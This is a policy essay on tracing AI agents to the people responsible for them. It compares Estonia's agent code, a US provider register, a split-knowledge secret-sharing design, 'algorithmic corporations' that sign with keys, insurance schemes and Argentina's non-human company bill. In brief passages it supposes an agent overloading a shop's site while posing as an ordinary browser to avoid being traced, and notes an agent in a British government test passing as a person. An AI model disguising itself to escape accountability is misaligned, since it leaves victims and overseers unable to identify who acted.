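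Regulating formation firms seems to have worked in several places, so the power to suspend a careless certifier, or to make it pay for some of the harm, would probably matter more than a strict written standard. RINA paid for part of the *Erika* damage, but only at the end of a very long case.

Removal from the register would hurt a well-known provider because its customers would notice, but a small provider could return as a new company within hours. American companies no longer have to report their owners to the Treasury, so the FTC couldn't rely on Treasury records to discover that the same people owned both companies.

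### Splitting the record in China

Chinese law already connects many online accounts to real people. Under the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, companies must ask for a user's real identity before they provide internet access, a phone line, a domain name, or a service for posting or messaging. In July 2025 the government introduced a voluntary online ID, which lets people prove who they are to a website with a code that doesn't contain their name. The state can still connect the code to the person.

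These rules apply to people and their accounts. If an agent posts from its operator's account, the account may identify the operator even if the agent is unregistered.

The split-knowledge design is a proposal in the July 2026 paper and is not part of Chinese law. Under this design, no party alone can link an agent to its operator, whereas with the online ID one authority can.

The simplest way to split a record like this is for one office to hold a list that matches agent numbers to random codes, and a second office to hold a list that matches those codes to names. Anyone who wants to match an agent number to a name then needs both lists.

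A mathematical version, called secret sharing, splits the name itself. Suppose the operator is number 4,217 in a list of names. A computer picks a random number from 0 to 9,999, say 9,350, and gives it to the first office. The second office gets 4,867, because the two numbers add up to 14,217, and dropping the first digit leaves 4,217. Each office's number could go with any entry in the list, so an employee who steals one of them learns nothing about who the operator is.

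The drawback is that a genuine request needs more people to cooperate. In the invented figures below, each office decides independently, granting 80 per cent of proper requests and 10 per cent of improper ones, such as those backed by a bribe.

| Who must cooperate | Proper request succeeds | Improper request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One office | 80% | 10% |
| Both of two offices | 64% | 1% |
| Any two of three offices | 90% | 3% |

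Requiring two offices to agree protects privacy best but leaves victims worse off. If any two of three offices are enough, victims do better than with a single office, and improper requests still succeed far less often. Secret sharing can also handle this arrangement, with slightly more complicated arithmetic.

This arrangement depends on the three offices being independent. If one government can give orders to all of them, an official can identify a critic with a single order, and the 3 per cent is meaningless. CNNIC's demand for photographs from people who already held .cn domains shows why a Chinese operator might doubt the arrangement. A custodian outside the government's control would offer more protection, but the police would probably object to needing its consent.

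Split knowledge could also repeat the failure of domain name redaction, after which victims seldom got registrants' details. If two offices each approved 29 per cent of requests, as in ICANN's pilot, and decided independently, a victim would succeed about 8 per cent of the time (0.29 × 0.29 ≈ 0.08). Cryptography can stop either office from disclosing a name alone, but it can't make both reply, so a duty to answer by a deadline would matter even more here than it does for domain registrars.

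### The three plans on the five links

| Link | Estonia's agent code | AI AGENT Act | Split-knowledge design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Individuals who choose to register | Providers, not their customers | Depends on who has to enrol |
| Binding | Good where a service checks the code and a strong credential | The victim must first recognise the provider's product | Depends on the agent presenting its identifier |
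| Accuracy | High, since the state already knows its residents | Rests on self-attestation or a private certifier | Only as good as the identity check at enrolment |
| Access | Authorities can look up the owner | The provider still holds the customer's name | Needs more than one party to cooperate |
| Reach | Good for people in Estonia | Removal, which matters most to established firms | No better abroad than any other national scheme |

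Estonia's register is weakest in coverage. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and will register only some of its residents' agents, and most agents that harm Estonians may well come from elsewhere. The American bill could cover far more agents, because a few large vendors supply many of them, but it does not extend to the deployer. The split-knowledge design deals mainly with access, which it deliberately makes more difficult in order to protect operators.

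The plans can be combined. For example, a vendor on the FTC's register could keep customers' names in split form and release them when a court and an independent custodian agreed. Estonia's mandates would also help in the United States or China, since they record what a user allowed an agent to do.

Each plan also carries a privacy risk. Flanagan's job-seeker would not want one number to connect her medical needs, her flight and her interview. Estonians already accept something like this from their own state, where many services share the personal code. If shops and websites abroad also asked for the agent code, they could connect a person's errands in a way the Estonian government never intended.

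### Who would register voluntarily?

Registration would be voluntary under Estonia's bill, so whether someone registers would depend on what the code gives them and what it might cost them later. Suppose a code gives access to services worth €50 a year, and being traceable means paying €10,000 for any serious harm. A careful user with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such harm in a year would pay €10 on average, so she registers. A fraudster who expects a 50 per cent chance of being caught if he registers would pay €5,000 on average, so he does not register.

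A voluntary register will therefore contain mostly people who don't expect to do any harm. It can still be useful, because honest deployers have accidents. OpenAI and AISI did not set out to attack anyone in July. But its coverage of harmful acts would overstate its coverage of damage. Suppose honest deployers cause 800 of 1,000 harmful acts and malicious ones cause the other 200, and each malicious act does ten times as much damage as an honest deployer's. If registered deployers cause 70 per cent of the honest group's acts and 5 per cent of the malicious group's, the register covers 570 acts, or 57 per cent, but only about 24 per cent of the damage.

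A few people who intend harm would register anyway. Some criminals used their real names in early domain registrations, and others overestimate how well they can hide. A fraudster could also pay someone to register a code for him, as buyers of shell companies pay nominee directors. A limit of one code per person would at least make this more expensive, because he would have to pay another stand-in each time a service blocked a code.

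Compulsory registration would affect honest deployers more than fraudsters. Deployers who don't register because it is a nuisance would have to, so the register would cover more accidents. Failing to register would itself become an offence, which is easier to prove than fraud. But a prosecutor would first have to find the unregistered deployer, which is the problem the register was supposed to solve. Britain has the same difficulty when companies list invented directors.

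A legal duty to register agents would also apply only within the country that imposed it. Fake shops left .dk when Denmark began to check identities, and an agent can move to a server abroad faster than a shop can move to a new web address. The burden would fall on people who stayed, including hobbyists who run an agent on a home computer and people with good reasons to hide from their own government.

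A state can put pressure on fraudsters by making registration a condition of something they need, as ports do with ships. In the example above, the fraudster would register only if the access were worth more than €5,000 to him. Few public websites are worth that much, but a bank account that can send large payments might be. Estonia's government runs many of the services that agents there will want to use, so its tax office, for example, could refuse agents that have no code, and the state wouldn't have to make every hobbyist register. The tax office would then have to recognise an agent that logged in as its user with the user's PINs.

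## Registered companies run by AI agents

Estonia's agent code would lead a victim to a person, but that person may be unable to pay for the damage. Lawyers and legislators have also proposed arranging money in advance to cover damage that agents cause, through an insurer, a compensation fund or a company that the agents run themselves.

### Insured software and electronic persons

In a 1996 article on liability for distributed AI, the American lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry" for software agents. A developer would submit an agent for testing, and the registry would quote a premium that rose with the agent's autonomy, then certify the agent once the developer had paid. If a certified agent was involved in damage, the registry would pay the victim without first working out who was at fault.

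Karnow's proposed registry would spare victims much of the work of tracing, since they would only have to show that a certified agent was involved. He expected computer systems to block uncertified agents, which would give developers a reason to pay for certification, but nobody built the registry.

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robots. It asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund for damage that insurance did not cover. Anyone could use a robot's number in an EU register to look up its fund and the limits on what the fund would pay. In the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused.

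The resolution had no legal force, and the Commission never proposed electronic personhood. Critics feared that manufacturers would use it to avoid liability. In October 2020 Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

### How an algorithmic corporation would work

The "algorithmic corporation" that Arbel and colleagues propose is also a legal person for AI, but it has human owners. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. AI agents would manage it, whereas Delaware, for example, requires a company's directors to be human. It would work like this:

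1. One or more people form the company and disclose that they own it. The company gets a unique number. If they sell it, the sale takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. The owner gives an AI manager the company's master key, a private cryptographic key.
3. The manager issues limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. One agent may inspect network settings but not change them, while another may spend up to $100.
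4. When an agent buys something, it signs the order with its token. The seller checks the signature against the registry and confirms that the token covers the purchase.
5. If both checks succeed, the purchase counts in law as the company's own act.
6. If something goes wrong, an investigator can follow the token back to the master key, the company and its owners.

The law would not recognise subagents, so the company could not argue that one had exceeded its instructions. If eighteen copies of a model all held tokens from the same company, nobody would have to decide whether they were one agent or eighteen. But an action would legally count as the company's only if it carried a valid signature.

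The registry would record each company's existence, owners and public keys. It could also list what each key authorises, such as trading one class of asset, committing up to $10,000 or acting until a certain date. A seller's software could check all this in a fraction of a second, whereas a bank checking whether someone may sign for an ordinary company might need phone calls, notarised papers or a board resolution.

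Arbel and colleagues are less clear about who could see the owners' names. They want changes of ownership on the public record, but they also compare the certificate to a credit card, where a shop can check that the card is valid while the bank keeps the record of whose it is. If the names were withheld, a victim would have to request them, as with domain names.

The algorithmic corporation exists only as a proposal in a law article. The closest existing laws are in Wyoming and Tennessee, which recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members govern them partly through software. Arbel and colleagues think moving from these laws to algorithmic corporations would be a modest step, though they would drop the blockchain technology behind most DAOs because its designers meant it to work anonymously and without the state.

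### Why the company would guard its keys

An agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and here the company would own both. Whoever holds the master key can spend these assets, or commit wrongs that will lead a court to seize them. A manager that had shared the key unwisely would have no legal remedy. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect managers to give broad permissions only to agents whose goals they share.

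In one example, two agents run on the same model, but one is trying to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. If the first controls the company, it might let the second compare taxi prices before trusting it with any money. Managers will sometimes misjudge which agents to trust, but companies that do so will lose their assets and close, so careful companies should survive.

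The argument is plausible for a company that has built up something worth protecting, but much weaker for one with $50 in its account, which risks only $50 by leaking its key. The owner can also empty a richer company by paying out its assets as dividends, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

Companies with a lot to lose can still be careless. OpenAI had plenty at stake when it let many of its research runs share one credential. An attacker who hijacked the manager could also take its key, as with Estonia's agent codes, but the victim of a fraud signed with that key could still sue the company.

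### One outage, signed and unsigned

Suppose a retailer owns an algorithmic corporation with $20,000 in assets, and the corporation runs an agent that watches prices. The agent sends a small shop's website so many requests that the site goes down, and the outage costs the shop $50,000.

If the agent signs its requests, the shop has the signatures in its log. The registry links them to the company and its owner, so the shop can sue the company without showing which copy of the agent sent the requests. The shop still has to prove that the company was legally at fault. If it wins, it collects $20,000. To collect the other $30,000, it must persuade a court to make the retailer pay personally.

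If the agent instead sends the same requests unsigned and presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, the company has legally done nothing. The shop has no number to look up, only a network address, as it would today. The retailer may still be liable for carelessness, but the shop would first have to find him.

A signature on another transaction might help the shop trace the company. If the agent rented its server, the hosting firm may have required a signed contract, and its records would then lead to the company. If the agent ran on a computer in the retailer's office, or on a server from a firm that didn't ask who its customers were, the shop has only the ordinary methods of investigation.

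The certificate is therefore most useful for harm done through a contract, such as an unpaid bill or a fraudulent sale, because an agent cannot complete a contract unless the other side accepts its signature. It is less useful for harms that need no one's acceptance, such as overloading a website or publishing a libel.

Signing also affects how much the owner can lose. In the signed case, the retailer's personal assets are normally safe. In the unsigned case, the company did not act, so on a strict reading its limited liability does not protect him, and he could owe the full $50,000. An owner therefore has a reason to have his agents sign everything, but only if he expects someone to find him.

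### Why registration would have to be compulsory

Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to prefer dealing with registered companies, since a company with property and a reputation can pay if something goes wrong. But they give four reasons why this preference would not be enough:

- A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its operator.
- A dishonest agent can present false credentials.
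- Sometimes both sides want secrecy, as in money laundering.
- Some businesses would rather not know, because checks cost money and drive customers away.

The proposal would eventually require agents to register and sign before taking economically significant actions, and businesses to check the signatures. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. A lighter version would cover only certain areas, such as finance, healthcare, driving and critical infrastructure.

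The shared liability may be the most important part, because a bank or hosting firm that might have to pay for an unregistered agent's damage would have a reason to check whether agents are registered. Similarly, American sellers of shell companies grew warier when an email mentioned the tax authority.

The scheme would not require any new identification from people acting for themselves. This protects privacy, but it also lets an agent avoid the certificate by passing as a person, as the agent in the British government test did.

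Owners could also register abroad. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 that companies run by algorithms would mostly be useful for crime and that the law should ban them. He worried, among other things, that they would move to the least regulated countries. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can impose rules where agents need access, such as to American markets or computing power. The record of port inspections supports this for owners who need that access, but it is less reassuring about someone who runs a freely downloadable model on a home computer.

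### Stand-in owners and empty companies

Requiring companies to have identified human owners does not ensure that those humans are in control. A fraudster can pay a stand-in to own an algorithmic corporation, much as nominee directors signed for SP Trading. Arbel and colleagues cite the US law on reporting beneficial owners as an example of how to identify owners. American companies no longer have to report under that law, so a US registry would have to make its own checks.

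A fraudster could also form a new company for each fraud and leave almost no assets in it. Arbel and colleagues expect the costs of registering and funding each company to discourage this. They add that splitting a business into many companies is inconvenient, and give the example that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

AT&T is a poor comparison, because it wants customers to know they are dealing with it. Shipowners who put each ship in a separate company are a better one. Registration is unlikely to cost much, since one company-formation agent would set up a British company for £14. Having to fund the company could be a barrier, but Arbel and colleagues do not set a minimum amount.

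Their other reply is that courts can sometimes make owners pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Courts may do this if a company has too little capital, if the owner mixes its money with their own, or if the company serves to hide a fraud. Limited liability never protects an owner who orders a wrongful act. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules aggressively to algorithmic corporations because new ones would be easy to create. If that weren't enough, they would accept removing limited liability altogether.

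This would work reasonably well against a solvent owner when the damage is large. A shop that is $30,000 short might spend more on a second legal fight than it could win. If the registered owner is a student who took $100 to sign a form, there is nothing to collect.

Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability as a default partly because it would encourage people to register. They also argue that making an owner pay deters nothing when nobody could practicably have prevented the harm. But an owner who can't control an agent can still choose not to run it. Someone also has to bear the loss, and it seems fairer to charge the person who profits from the agent than the shop that was harmed.

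### Minimum capital or compulsory insurance

A government could require each company to hold a minimum amount of capital, or to carry insurance as tankers must. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500,000 of damage, and precautions costing $3,000 a year would reduce the chance to 0.2 per cent. The precautions would prevent an average of $4,000 of damage a year, so they are worth taking. How much the owner saves by taking them depends on how much of the owner's money is at risk.

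| What stands behind the company | Owner's average yearly saving from precautions | Most a victim can collect |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of capital | $80 | $10,000 |
| $100,000 of capital | $800 | $100,000 |
| $375,000 of capital | $3,000 | $375,000 |
| Full insurance, with a premium that reflects the risk | $4,000 | $500,000 |

With capital alone, the owner breaks even on precautions when

minimum capital = yearly cost of precautions ÷ reduction in the yearly chance of harm

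Here that is $3,000 ÷ 0.008 = $375,000, which would exclude most hobbyists and many small firms. Insurance would cost about $5,000 a year without the precautions and $1,000 with them, plus the insurer's expenses. Insurance gives the owner a stronger reason to be careful and pays the victim in full without tying up a large sum.

Insurance works this well only if the insurer can tell careful owners from careless ones. Insurers have long records of tanker accidents but little experience with agents, and agents, unlike tankers, may fail together. With 1,000 such companies and independent risks, an insurer would expect about ten claims a year, or $5 million, and rarely more than twice that. If all the companies ran on one model, and a flaw in it struck every company in the same year once a century, the average cost would still be $5 million a year, but the insurer would owe $500 million in the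 year the flaw struck. A public fund might have to cover losses on that scale, as the 1992 Fund does for large oil spills.

Whether the deployer should pay regardless of fault is still unsettled. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns that imposing such strict liability before deployers can manage and insure the risk will hold back the use of agents. The paper proposes registering AI systems as legal objects tied to one or more identified people or companies. This would make an agent more like a ship than a company, so an injured party would claim against whoever is responsible for it. If that is an underfunded company, the victim may still not be paid in full.

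A victim would also need to know that the insurance was real. The registry could list each company's insurer and the date its cover ends, and a bank or hosting firm could confirm both before dealing with the company. Without these checks, a company run by an agent could, like a tanker, hold a certificate from an invented insurer that would pay victims nothing.

### Legal protection as a reward

Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, has proposed a tiered system that offers legal protection in return for registration. Neither this system nor the algorithmic corporation is law. Arbel and colleagues would also start with a reward, using limited liability to attract owners, but they expect registration to become compulsory later.

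How well a reward for registering works depends on how much the deployer has to lose. Suppose registering caps damages at $100,000, and a firm with $1 million in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500,000 of damage. The cap lowers the firm's average yearly loss from $500 to $100, so it will register if that costs less than $400 a year. A deployer with only $2,000 can't lose more than that with or without the cap, so the cap is worth nothing to him.

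Legal protection would therefore mostly attract deployers who could have paid for their damage anyway. A victim would find them more easily but might collect less, because the cap leaves $400,000 of the loss unpaid. A tier that required insurance for the full amount in exchange for protecting the owner would avoid this but would make the offer less attractive to deployers.

### Argentina's "non-human" companies

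On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. President Javier Milei promoted it in the Financial Times as creating a "non-human corporation". PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that AI agents or robots would operate such a company, which could have human shareholders but would not need any. This is almost the reverse of the algorithmic corporation, which relies entirely on human ownership for tracing.

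Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, told a Senate committee in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Others raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). If a company has no human owners or manager, anyone it harms can collect only what the company itself holds, and courts have no human owner to hold responsible.

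The government made a concession in August. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling party in the Senate, announced that every automated company would need a responsible person. On 20 August the bill was still before the Senate's General Legislation Committee, with more hearings to come.

The change may achieve less than it seems to, because the person responsible might not have to be a human being. Bullrich spoke of human beings taking responsibility, but she also said that the management body would need at least one "legal person", such as a company, able to control the automated systems. If the final law accepts a company in this role, a victim could trace an agent to an automated company and from there to a shell company. CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* notes that the draft, before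 the change, would not have given each agent its own ID. The victim would therefore also need some other way to connect the act to the automated company.

A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, deals with part of this. *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* combines rules for automated companies with the identification of beneficial owners. It also provides for registration within 24 hours, which leaves little time to check whether a named owner is really in control.
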